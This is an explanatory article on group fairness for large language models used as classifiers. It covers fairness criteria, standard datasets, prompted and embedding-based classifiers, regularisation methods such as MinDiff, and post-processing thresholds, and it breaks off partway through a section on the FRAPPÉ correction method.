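# Fairness interventions for large language models: which classical methods carry over and which new ones appear

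## Group fairness and how a language model is used as a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as comments into toxic and harmless, or loan applicants into those who will probably repay and those who will not. Group fairness requires some rate of its decisions or errors to be equal across groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or religion. Researchers developed most methods for meeting this requirement on classifiers trained for a single task with labelled examples. A large language model (LLM), which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), can make the same decisions from a written instruction, with no training for the task. The definitions of fairness carry over unchanged, but whether a given method does depends on how the model produces its decision and how much of the model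 the deployer (the person or organisation putting it to use) can access.

### Three criteria

Write A for a person's group, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the classifier's decision, each of them 0 or 1. Demographic parity requires that both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Researchers report a violation either as the difference between the two rates, where 0 means equality, or as the smaller rate divided by the larger, where 1 means equality. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with rates of 0.23 for women and 0.35 for men, a difference of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.66. The ratio is closer to the "80% rule" in American discrimination law, under which the lower rate should be at least four-fifths of the higher.

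The true label does not appear in the formula. A lender could therefore satisfy demographic parity by approving reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised this objection and proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity restricts the comparison to people who deserve the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would in fact repay:

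P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Each side is a true positive rate. In toxicity detection the positive label is the harmful one, so those who deserve the favourable outcome are the harmless comments, with Y = 0. Equal opportunity then means equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. The usual measure of its violation is the largest gap in either rate between any two groups.

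Suppose a toxicity classifier goes through 150 comments about each of two groups.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless comments flagged as toxic | 10 | 19 |
| Toxic comments | 50 | 50 |
| Toxic comments flagged as toxic | 40 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of all comments left up | 0.67 | 0.61 |

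The false positive ratio is 1.9, meaning that the classifier flags harmless comments about one group nearly twice as often as those about the other. This violates equal opportunity. The classifier also violates equalized odds, by 0.09, although the true positive rates are equal. It does fairly well on demographic parity, leaving up 100 comments about group 0 and 91 about group 1, a ratio of 0.91 that would pass the four-fifths rule. The difference in false positives is therefore barely visible in the overall rates.

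These proportions are realistic. In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) prompted Google's PaLM 2 S to detect toxic comments and found that its false positive rate was 1.89 times as high for comments mentioning Muslims as for comments mentioning Christians. Their test set had 21,577 comments. With only 100 harmless comments per group, as in the table, the standard error of the gap is about five percentage points, so a gap of nine could be chance.

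The fairness criteria can conflict when the groups differ in base rate (the share of a group whose true label is positive). If 40% of one group and 20% of the other would repay a loan, a classifier that makes no errors satisfies equalized odds but misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

A classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies all three criteria but is useless, so a fairness figure means little without the accuracy beside it. Equal opportunity and equalized odds require true labels, but demographic parity does not. Cherepanova and colleagues chose demographic parity for that reason, since people tend to turn to an LLM when they have few labelled examples. All three criteria require knowing each person's group, at least for the measurement. The decision itself may use the sensitive attribute (group-aware) or not (group-blind).

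### The recurring datasets

Five datasets supply most of the experimental evidence.

- Civil Comments holds about 1.8 million comments from English-language news sites, posted between 2015 and 2017. Annotators labelled all of them for toxicity and about 450,000 for the identities they mention, according to Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*.
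- Adult holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and sex is the usual sensitive attribute.
- ACS Income poses the same question on 1,664,500 records from 2018. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built it as a replacement for Adult.
- COMPAS holds the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities assessed in 2013 and 2014 with a commercial risk score of that name. The task is to predict whether a defendant reoffends within two years, and race is the sensitive attribute.
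- Bias in Bios holds short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 occupations. The text does not state the person's sex as a separate field, but the pronouns usually give it away.

In Civil Comments, the "group" is the one a comment mentions, regardless of who wrote it. Up to ten annotators labelled each comment, and they often disagreed, so researchers must choose how many votes make a comment toxic. Atwood and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least one annotator did, whereas *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) used the majority label. False positive rates computed under these two rules are not comparable.

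The Adult dataset uses an unusual income threshold of $50,000. In 1994 about 24% of Americans with an income earned more than that, but only about 11% of women did, so even a perfect classifier would fall well short of demographic parity. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and varied the threshold. Equalising the groups reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. Results on Adult may therefore understate how much equalising groups reduces accuracy elsewhere.

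The commercial risk score COMPAS became well known in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that it had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, it wrongly rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants as lower risk, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) recounts.

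### Group fairness and the counterfactual test

Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of group, true label and decision, not on how the classifier arrived at the decision. The criteria therefore apply to an LLM without any change, but they cannot show whether a classifier reacted to a person's sex or to something correlated with it.

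The counterfactual test checks whether a decision changes when the tester changes only the sign of group membership, such as a name or the entry for sex. The benchmark *AgentFairBench* (2026) gives each fictional profile six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders, and keeps the work history or financial details the same. A test that changes names measures the response to everything a name suggests, not only race.

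A classifier can pass this test completely and still violate group fairness. For example, a model may predict income from records without ever using the entry for sex. If women in the data work fewer hours on average, or in lower-paid occupations, the model will predict a high income for a smaller share of women than of men. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) deleted sex and race from the Adult records before any model read them, so no decision could change with the entry for sex. The most accurate classifier they derived from an LLM still gave men and women the favourable prediction at rates that differed by 0.177.

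Measurements on COMPAS show that one classifier can do better than another on one of these properties and worse on the other. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness of ChatGPT*, had an early ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo, predict reoffending under eight prompts. Flipping the defendant's race changed between 3% and 6% of the decisions, but the rates of predicted reoffending for Black and white defendants still differed by 26 to 33 percentage points. The prompt also contained the number of earlier charges and the COMPAS score, which the flip left unchanged. Li and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the same data. Flipping race changed 27% of its decisions, but its rates for the two groups differed by only 13 points.

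A model can show a small gap between women and men and still change its decisions when a patient's gender is swapped. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had five LLMs assign emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency from a written summary, then swapped the patient's gender and first name. With Gemini-3-Flash, 11.7% of the assignments changed, yet the shares of women and men in the two most urgent levels differed by only 2.1 percentage points. Many of the changes ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. The figures also differ partly because the first counts any change of level, while the second is affected only by moves into or out of the two most urgent levels.

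The counterfactual test also needs a check for noise, since an LLM does not always give the same answer twice. Gemini-3-Flash was stable, with only 0.4% of its assignments changing when Young and Matthews submitted the same summary a second time. Their most striking result, a 43.8% change rate for Nemotron-3-Super, is less reliable. When they removed name, age and gender, so that the two versions of a patient should have been identical, 63.5% of the model's assignments still differed. Because the model was this unstable, the 43.8% rate is weak evidence that gender affected its assignments.

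*Belief-Sim* (2026) cautions that a low change rate does not guarantee fairness either, because a model can pick up group membership indirectly through correlated information. Much research on bias in LLMs measures stereotypes in the text a model writes, which is a separate matter from group fairness. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that removing stereotypes may not equalise decision rates on tabular data, where the labels are unevenly spread across groups.

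### The three classical stages

Methods for making a trained classifier fair fall into three families. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), a software package for fairness in language processing, distinguishes them by the stage of model production at which they apply.

- Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some examples more weight so that group and label are no longer associated.
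- In-processing changes the training itself, for example by adding to the objective a penalty that grows with the disparity between groups.
- Post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model, for example by setting a different decision threshold for each group.

Pre-processing and in-processing both require training a model on the task. Post-processing instead adjusts the model's output, and a numerical score leaves far more room for adjustment than a yes-or-no answer.

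### From a prompt to a decision

A prompted classifier is an LLM that decides from an instruction. The procedure has four steps.

1. The deployer puts the case into text. A comment is text already. A row of a table becomes a list of column names and values, such as "Age: 39" and "Class of worker: State government employee". The wording matters: the census codes the class of worker as "COW", and Xian and colleagues got better predictions on Adult in preliminary trials when they replaced raw codes with plain descriptions.
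2. The deployer wraps the text in an instruction. Atwood and colleagues placed theirs after the comment, telling the model to output Yes if the comment was toxic and No otherwise.
3. The model computes a score for every token that could come next. The deployer reads off only the log probabilities of the permitted answers, here Yes and No. These are the token scores.
4. A softmax turns the two scores into a probability, and the deployer compares it with a threshold.

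With s for a token score, the softmax is

P(toxic) = exp(s_Yes) / (exp(s_Yes) + exp(s_No))

If the log probability of Yes is −0.4 and that of No is −1.6, the model gives Yes a probability of 0.67 and No 0.20, and the rest goes to other tokens. The softmax over Yes and No ignores the rest, so the score for Yes is 0.67 / 0.87, or about 0.77. The classifier therefore flags the comment at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

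This procedure does not change the model's weights. The deployer may add demonstrations, which are labeled examples, to the prompt (Li and colleagues used four), but these are only additional input text. Prompting without demonstrations is called zero-shot prompting, and prompting with them is called few-shot prompting.

An embedding-based classifier uses the same wrapped text but ignores the model's answer. The deployer takes the final layer's activations, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model (4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B), and trains a small classifier, commonly logistic regression, on these lists and the true labels. The LLM stays frozen, but training the small classifier involves training data and an objective, so the deployer can apply all the classical fairness methods.

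The embedding-based classifier requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals. In experiments by Atwood and colleagues, who had some 405,000 training comments, it separated toxic from harmless comments better than the prompted classifier but was less fair before any correction. Its false positive ratio was 2.24 for comments mentioning Muslims and 1.71 for comments mentioning Jewish people, compared with 1.89 and 1.48 for the prompted classifier.

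### Access levels

Many commercial models don't give deployers access to activations or a full set of token scores. The access level, meaning what the deployer can reach, limits which interventions they can use, regardless of how effective those interventions are.

| Access level | What the deployer obtains | Possible classifiers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | The whole model | Prompted, embedding-based or retrained | Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 |
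| Token scores | Log probabilities of possible answers | Prompted, with a probability | GPT-4o |
| Text only | The written answer | Prompted, with a bare Yes or No | Claude Sonnet, as Cherepanova and colleagues used it |

Terms for levels of model access vary across the literature. Atwood and colleagues use "grey-box" for access to either the token scores or the final-layer activations, and "black-box" for anything less, although many interfaces provide scores but not activations.

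At the text-only level, the deployer sees that the model answered Yes, but not how close it was to answering No. The deployer can estimate this by asking the same question repeatedly with some randomness switched on and counting the answers. Seven Yes answers out of ten give an estimated probability of 0.7, but this takes ten times as many queries and gives estimates only in steps of 0.1. The deployer can instead ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers.

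Access to token scores can also be partial. When Xian and colleagues used GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. That is enough for a Yes or No question, but Bias in Bios has 28 occupations, so some could be missing. The researchers gave each missing occupation a score of −50, which treats it as practically impossible.

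## Fairness regularisation and why a prompted model leaves it nothing to train

To train a classifier, a developer adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it that turn an input into a score) until a quantity called the loss is small. For a yes-or-no task the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. Fairness regularisation adds a second quantity:

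total loss = task loss + λ × disparity

The disparity term measures how differently the classifier treats two groups. Before training, the developer sets the term's weight, λ (lambda), to zero or more. A weight of zero gives ordinary training, and higher values give up more accuracy for less disparity. Retraining the classifier at many values of λ traces the trade-off curve, the best accuracy obtainable at each level of disparity.

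Developers penalise differences in the scores behind the decisions instead of the more obvious disparity term, the gap in false positive rates, because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A false positive rate counts the comments that score above a threshold, and a very small change in a parameter usually moves no comment across it.

### MinDiff

Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, gave the name MinDiff to a family of such penalties. Their version takes only the examples whose true label is 0, such as harmless comments, and compares the scores f(X) of the two groups:

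total loss = task loss + λ × MMD(f(X₀), f(X₁) | Y = 0)

If harmless comments about both groups have the same distribution of scores, their false positive rates are equal at every threshold. Researchers in toxicity detection call this equal opportunity. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) applies the same penalty to examples whose true label is 1, which narrows the gap in false negative rates.

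MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two samples:

MMD = average k within group 0 − 2 × average k between the groups + average k within group 1

Here k is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are. Prost and colleagues mainly used the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / l²), which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length l sets how fast it falls. When the two samples are alike, scores are as similar between the groups as within them, so the terms cancel.

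A penalty that compares only average scores would be simpler, but it can miss a large disparity. Suppose two harmless comments about group 0 both score 0.5, while two about group 1 score 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are equal, yet a threshold of 0.6 flags one comment about group 1 and none about group 0. With l = 0.1, the value Prost and colleagues used, the MMD between the two groups' scores is 1.5.

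Without a penalty, a small neural network trained on Adult was 84.5% accurate and had a false positive gap of 0.12 between men and women. An earlier penalty, on the correlation between score and group, never brought the gap below 0.02, and at its strongest it cut accuracy to about 65%. That is worse than predicting a low income for everyone, which is right about 76% of the time and leaves no gap. The MMD penalty brought the gap below 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83%. On a production classifier, neither penalty hurt performance on the main task. The false positive ratio between the protected group and the majority was 5.22 with the correlation penalty and 2.82 with MMD, which is still far from equal.

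### One batch by hand

Training computes each adjustment from a handful of examples called a batch. In this example, the batch has six comments, and the disparity term is the squared difference between the average scores of harmless comments about each group, which is what MMD becomes with the simplest kernel, k(x, y) = xy. The harmless comments about group 0 score 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2. Those about group 1 score 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.5. The disparity is therefore (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. The average cross-entropy is 0.389, so the total loss at λ = 1 is 0.479.

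The gradient shows which way to move each number to reduce the loss. The classifier computes a raw score z for each comment and converts it into a probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The task loss pushes z by (true label − p) / 6. The penalty applies only to harmless comments and pushes z by 0.3 × p × (1 − p), upwards for comments about group 0 and downwards for comments about group 1.

| Comment | Score p | Push from task loss | Push from penalty | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 |
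|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, harmless | 0.1 | −0.017 | +0.027 | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Group 0, harmless | 0.3 | −0.050 | +0.063 | −0.019 | +0.013 |
| Group 1, harmless | 0.4 | −0.067 | −0.072 | −0.103 | −0.139 |
| Group 1, harmless | 0.6 | −0.100 | −0.072 | −0.136 | −0.172 |
| Group 0, toxic | 0.8 | +0.033 | 0 | +0.033 | +0.033 |
| Group 1, toxic | 0.8 | +0.033 | 0 | +0.033 | +0.033 |

At λ = 0.5, training pushes the scores of all four harmless comments down, as it should, and pushes harder on those about group 1. At λ = 1, it pushes the scores of harmless comments about group 0 up, so part of the gap closes because the classifier gets worse for the group it had treated better.

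Training changes a score by changing the parameters that produce it. In logistic regression, each parameter is a weight on one feature of the text, and it moves in proportion to the sum of the pushes on the comments that have the feature. If a feature is present in the three comments about group 1 and absent from the others, its pushes add up to −0.133 without the penalty and −0.277 at λ = 1, so the weight falls about twice as fast with the penalty. The toxic comment about group 1 has the same feature, so a higher λ lowers its score too and may cause the classifier to miss it.

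### Constraints and adversaries

With a penalty, the developer sets λ and accepts whatever disparity results. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, let the developer set the permitted disparity instead. Their method looks for the classifier with the lowest error among those that satisfy

disparity ≤ c

where c is the limit, and the algorithm finds the multiplier that plays the part of λ. It works in rounds:

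1. Each constraint has a multiplier, which rises when the current classifier violates the constraint.
2. The algorithm converts the multipliers into a cost for each possible error on each training example. If the classifier flags too many harmless comments about group 1, flagging them becomes more expensive.
3. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a new classifier on the reweighted examples.
4. The rounds stop when neither new multipliers nor a new classifier would improve matters by more than a set tolerance.

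The result is a collection of classifiers. The system picks one at random for each decision, so the same case can receive different answers at different times, but the method guarantees that its error is close to the lowest possible under the constraint. Agarwal and colleagues treat the learning algorithm as a black box, but it must still accept weighted examples and return a new classifier, which a frozen language model does not do.

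Adversarial training replaces the formula for disparity with a second model. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained an adversary to predict a person's group from the classifier's score. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the score helps it only if the score contains information about the group that the label does not. Each update to the classifier follows the gradient of the task loss, minus any component that would help the adversary, plus a term that increases the adversary's error. If the adversary does no better with the score than without it, the score adds no information about the group.

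On Adult this lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5% and brought the error rates of men and women close together. The classifier correctly identified 327 high-earning women, up from 325, and 1,840 high-earning men, down from 2,062. False positives fell from 697 to 533 among men and rose from 120 to 313 among women. As in the six-comment batch, much of the equality came from the classifier doing worse for the group that had the better rate.

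Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings make training diverge quickly. Prost and colleagues prefer a fixed penalty partly because of this instability. All of these methods use each person's group during training, but none needs it when the classifier makes a decision.

### No parameters change

*Inducing Group Fairness in LLM-Based Decisions* (Atwood, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024), another version of the toxicity study described earlier, states that regularisation does "not carry over" to classifiers built by prompting. The reason it gives is that MinDiff acts during training, and prompting involves none. Wider research on language models supplies four further reasons, some much stronger than others.

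Suppose the scores for the six comments came from a prompted model. We can still compute the total loss, which is 0.389 + 0.09λ. Raising λ from 1 to 5 increases the loss from 0.479 to 0.839 but changes none of the scores. With a fixed model and a fixed prompt, the formula measures disparity without reducing it.

Atwood and colleagues add that a prompt is a poor substitute for the penalty, because group fairness is a property of a population and the model processes one comment at a time under the same instruction. A prompt also has no parameter like λ for choosing a point on the trade-off curve.

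The deployer can still use the formula, however, to choose between prompts. Suppose a second prompt gives a task loss of 0.42 and a disparity of 0.04 on the same comments. At λ = 0.5 the first prompt has the lower total, 0.434 against 0.440. At λ = 1 the second does, 0.460 against 0.479. λ has the same meaning as before, so the objective still applies to a prompted model. But without a gradient to follow, the deployer can only pick the best prompt from a fixed list, rather than minimise the objective through training.

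A deployer who starts from a language model can still train some parameters, such as those of a small classifier on the model's activations, a soft prompt or an adapter. Later sections cover soft prompts and adapters.

### The weights may be out of reach

A gradient step requires knowing how each score depends on each parameter. Deployers who can see only token scores or text cannot compute this for the language model, even if they have the data and money to train it.

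Whether a deployer can train a model depends on their access to its weights. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 or Gemma 3 and train them with whatever loss they like. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) lists four reasons why people prompt a model instead of fine-tuning it (training it further on a task): restricted weights, too little computing power, too few examples and too little expertise. The last three apply to open models as well.

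If deployers of a closed model cannot apply the penalty, the company that makes the model might apply it before release, since it has the weights. Whether that would work depends on what the company can know about later uses, and on whether changes to a general model affect the decisions people make with it.

### Two labels for every example

MinDiff compares harmless comments about one group with harmless comments about another, so each comment it compares needs a toxicity label and a group label. Deployers who chose prompting because they lacked labelled examples may have neither kind of label.

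Fairness regularisation does not need a group label for every training example, because only the penalty uses group labels. The task loss can use every example with a task label. Prost and colleagues designed MinDiff for data in which the group is known for only a fraction of the examples. In Civil Comments, for example, only about a quarter of the comments have identity labels. A penalty for demographic parity needs no task labels. A language model can guess missing group labels, but it makes errors, which a later section examines.

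Small groups are harder to handle because each batch contains few examples of them. In the experiment on Adult, each batch held 256 examples. If 2% of comments mention a group, a batch of that size contains about five such comments, and even fewer harmless ones. The penalty then compares a handful of scores with a couple of hundred, so its value will vary widely from batch to batch by chance unless the developer oversamples comments about the group.

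A shortage of labels is a problem for any method of reducing a false positive gap, not just regularisation, because measuring the gap requires comments with both labels. Without them, a deployer cannot tell whether a fairness instruction in the prompt has worked. Regularisation differs only in needing more of these comments, since training takes more examples than measurement and they must be kept separate from those used for the final test.

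### The maker does not know the task or the population

Disparity is defined for a particular task and population, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know either in advance. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) base their argument in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* on this problem. Developers of conventional systems usually aim for fairness in one place, such as a court district whose demographics are known. A language model's training text has no such target population, and people use the model for tasks its developers didn't specify. The paper also cites a proof by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can be fair on every data distribution it might encounter.

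Suppose a model approves 80% of salaried loan applicants and 40% of self-employed ones, regardless of group. In one city, half of each group is salaried, so the model approves 60% of both groups and satisfies demographic parity. In another city, 75% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 are salaried, so the same model approves 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. A fairness penalty computed on data from the first city would have been zero throughout training, so it would not have changed the model.

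Which attributes are sensitive also depends on the task. A lender may want gender to have no influence on a decision, while a person editing an email about a dispute at work may need the model to notice it, and a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing this information for the lender makes the model worse for the other two. Anthis and colleagues argue that developers would have to change the relevant associations for one task only, and that current methods cannot do this reliably.

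The last difficulty is that combining two fair components can produce an unfair system. Suppose an employer requires approval from two screening models, each of which passes half of each group. If both models pass the same people in group 0, half of that group gets through. If their choices in group 1 are independent, only a quarter of that group does. The employer's procedure then violates demographic parity even though each model satisfies it.

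These arguments are strong against a model that is fair in general, but much weaker against regularisation for a particular use. A company that filters comments on its own site knows the task, and it can sample the comments and choose the groups to compare. Anthis and colleagues accept that people can use language models as narrow classifiers, though they note that developers mainly advertise them for other uses. They also regard evaluation in a specific context as tractable. The example of the two cities applies equally to any small classifier trained in one place and moved to another, and nobody has treated that as a reason to stop regularising small classifiers.

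Even if a model cannot be perfectly fair everywhere, it may still become fairer in many places. Anthis and colleagues did not develop their claims mathematically, and they leave open how far a real system can satisfy the criteria. Several research groups have tested a version of this empirical question by reducing bias in a model and then measuring its decisions.

### Less bias in the model need not mean fairer decisions

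Intrinsic bias is the bias researchers find in a model before anyone applies it to a task. A typical test checks whether the model finds "she is a nurse" more probable than "he is a nurse". In 2022 the evidence suggested that reducing intrinsic bias did little to make the model's later decisions fairer. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model by present standards, to name the occupation in a Bias in Bios biography and to detect toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they removed the direction in the model's word representations that encodes gender, added random noise, or discarded the pretraining altogether.

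The gender correction barely changed the classifier's decisions. However strong the correction, the fine-tuned classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she". The fine-tuning data explained far more of this disparity than intrinsic bias did. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. A change in intrinsic bias as large as the correction achieved for nurses went with a 0.5% change in that ratio.

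The toxicity task was an exception, as adding noise or omitting pretraining modestly reduced the median disparity, but not the largest ones, such as the disparity against comments containing the word "gay". When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation in the fine-tuning data, the pattern of disparities stayed almost the same.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had earlier reported a more encouraging result, that a model first fine-tuned with a bias-reducing objective kept some of the benefit when its users fine-tuned it again without one. Steed and colleagues still read their own results as broadly supporting this approach, because both studies show that fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

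A prompted model has no fine-tuning data for the task, so nothing overwrites what it learned before. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) notes that the earlier studies had not covered this case. Sivakumar and colleagues tested it with versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral. The models had to decide which of two occupations in a sentence a pronoun referred to. For each occupation, the researchers computed how much more often a model chose it with "he" than with "she", once from the probabilities of plain text continuations and once from prompted answers. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of figures correlated at 0.94 or higher. On a question-answering test of other characteristics, the correlations ranged from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

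This is good evidence that prompting leaves the pattern of a model's associations in place, but it does not show that debiasing the model would make prompted decisions fair. Both measurements used the same sentences, so some agreement was likely. The correlation also does not measure the size of the bias. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a plain prompt, while the correlation stayed at 0.94. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and working out what a pronoun refers to is quite different from deciding on a loan.

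The most direct test so far uses a penalty much like the one in fairness regularisation. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, fine-tuned three open models on questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Their loss includes the term

(P(stereotyped answer) − P(opposite answer))²

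along with terms that lower the first probability, raise the second and keep the model's behaviour on neutral text close to the original. The squared term turned out to be essential. When they trained the Gemma model without it, the probability of the stereotyped answer went from 0.81 to 0, which replaces one bias with its reverse. With the term it settled at 0.45.

They then used the altered models to predict income on Adult, employment on American census data, and credit risk on a German dataset, without any further fairness measure. In the version where they fine-tuned the model for each task, 23 of 27 comparisons of fairness improved. Most of the gains were small. On Adult, the gap between the two answers to the stereotype questions had shrunk by about 85% to 93%, depending on the model, but the difference between men and women in predicted high incomes shrank by only 2% to 3%:

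| Model | Answer gap before | Answer gap after | Demographic parity difference on Adult before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 | 0.059 | 0.308 | 0.303 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 | 0.092 | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 | 0.029 | 0.342 | 0.331 |

On the German data, Llama's demographic parity difference more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118. That dataset is small, so some of the change in either direction may be due to chance.

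Adult's labels probably explain part of this. Most of the high earners in the training records are men, and a classifier can learn this from those records even if it has lost every stereotype about women and money. Arzaghi and colleagues always trained a classifier on the task, either by fine-tuning the model or by fitting logistic regression to its activations, so their results do not show what happens when the debiased model answers from a prompt alone.

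The wider literature remains divided. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews it and concludes that a model's intrinsic bias score can change while its later behaviour stays the same. Regularising a general model in advance may therefore do some good, but deployers cannot assume that a better stereotype score means fairer decisions, so they have to measure the decisions.

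### Inapplicable or ineffective

Of the five reasons, only the absence of training rules the method out, because a penalty on parameters has no effect when no parameters change. Closed weights prevent some deployers from changing some parameters. Most of the alternatives also need labels. The last two reasons are problems for a maker who hopes to settle fairness for every later use, but not for a deployer who trains something for one task.

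None of this is evidence that regularisation fails on language models. For that, someone would have to train a model with the penalty and find that the gap remained. But when Atwood and colleagues trained a small classifier on PaLM 2's activations, MinDiff gave a better trade-off than the other methods they tried.

Fairness regularisation could fail on a large model that somebody does train, because a network with billions of parameters may fit its training labels perfectly and give every harmless training comment a score near zero. The gap among those comments is then also near zero, whatever λ is, while the gap on new comments can remain wide. A logistic regression with 4,096 weights and several hundred thousand comments runs little risk of this, but a developer who fine-tunes the entire model has to check the gap on comments held back from training.

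## Correcting the model's scores after it has answered

Post-processing is the classical stage that suits a prompted model best, because it begins after the model has produced its output. The deployer does not need gradients or access to the weights, only the model's scores, or at least its answers, and a sample of cases with known labels and groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates a post-processing method for this reason. Post-processing works even if a vendor retrains its model on its own schedule, or offers an interface that returns predictions without showing how the model was built.

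### A separate threshold for each group

The best-known method, from Hardt and colleagues, keeps the model's scores and gives each group its own decision threshold. The toxicity classifier from the first section flags 10% of harmless comments about group 0 and 19% of those about group 1, and catches 80% of the toxic comments about each. The deployer can raise the threshold for group 1 until the classifier flags only 10% of its harmless comments. The classifier will then also miss more toxic comments about group 1, and might catch only 70% of them. It now satisfies equal opportunity, using only two fixed thresholds.

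Equalized odds is harder to reach because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups. Each threshold gives a group one pair of rates, and the pairs for all thresholds form the group's ROC curve. Two groups' curves may not cross at a useful point. In the example, at a false positive rate of 0.10, the classifier catches 80% of toxic comments about group 0 but only 70% of those about group 1. Hardt and colleagues close such gaps by randomizing some decisions for the group with the better curve. If the deployer randomly overturns 13% of the flags on comments about group 0 and randomly flags 1.4% of the group's other comments, group 0's rates also become 0.10 and 0.70. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds can therefore perform no better for any group than for the one it serves worst.

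The method also works at the text-only access level, but it loses more accuracy than it does with scores. With only Yes and No answers, the deployer can only choose how often to overturn each answer for each group. Lowering the false positive rate for group 1 from 0.19 to 0.10 means overturning 47% of its Yes answers at random, which cuts the share of toxic comments caught from 80% to 42%. With scores, that share fell only to 70%, because a higher threshold removes the least certain flags first.

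The deployer needs the score, group and true label of each case in a sample to set the thresholds, but only the score and group to make each decision afterwards. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is the best possible estimate of the true label, no fair classifier can beat the best one derived from the score and the group, and that a nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal classifier. These results don't guarantee the same for a prompted model's token scores, because nobody has fitted those scores to the task.

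Researchers applied group-specific post-processing to language models before prompting became common. Xian and colleagues describe work from 2022 in which Baldini and others applied the method of Hardt and colleagues, and a later method, to the outputs of language models they had fine-tuned.

The main obstacle is that the deployer must know the group when making the decision. A lender often cannot ask applicants for their ethnicity before scoring them, and guessing it raises ethical objections. In toxicity detection the group is usually visible in the comment, but the deployer still needs a way to detect it and a rule for comments that mention two groups. A later section covers whether the law allows different thresholds for different groups.

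### Adding a correction to the score

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, removed the need to know the group at the moment of decision. Their method trains a small second model, T, whose output shifts the first model's score:

corrected logit = original logit + T(x)

The logit is the raw score before it is converted into a probability. For a prompted classifier, it is the token score for Yes minus the token score for No. The correction T(x) depends on the case x, such as the text of a comment or the columns of a record, but does not take a group label as input.

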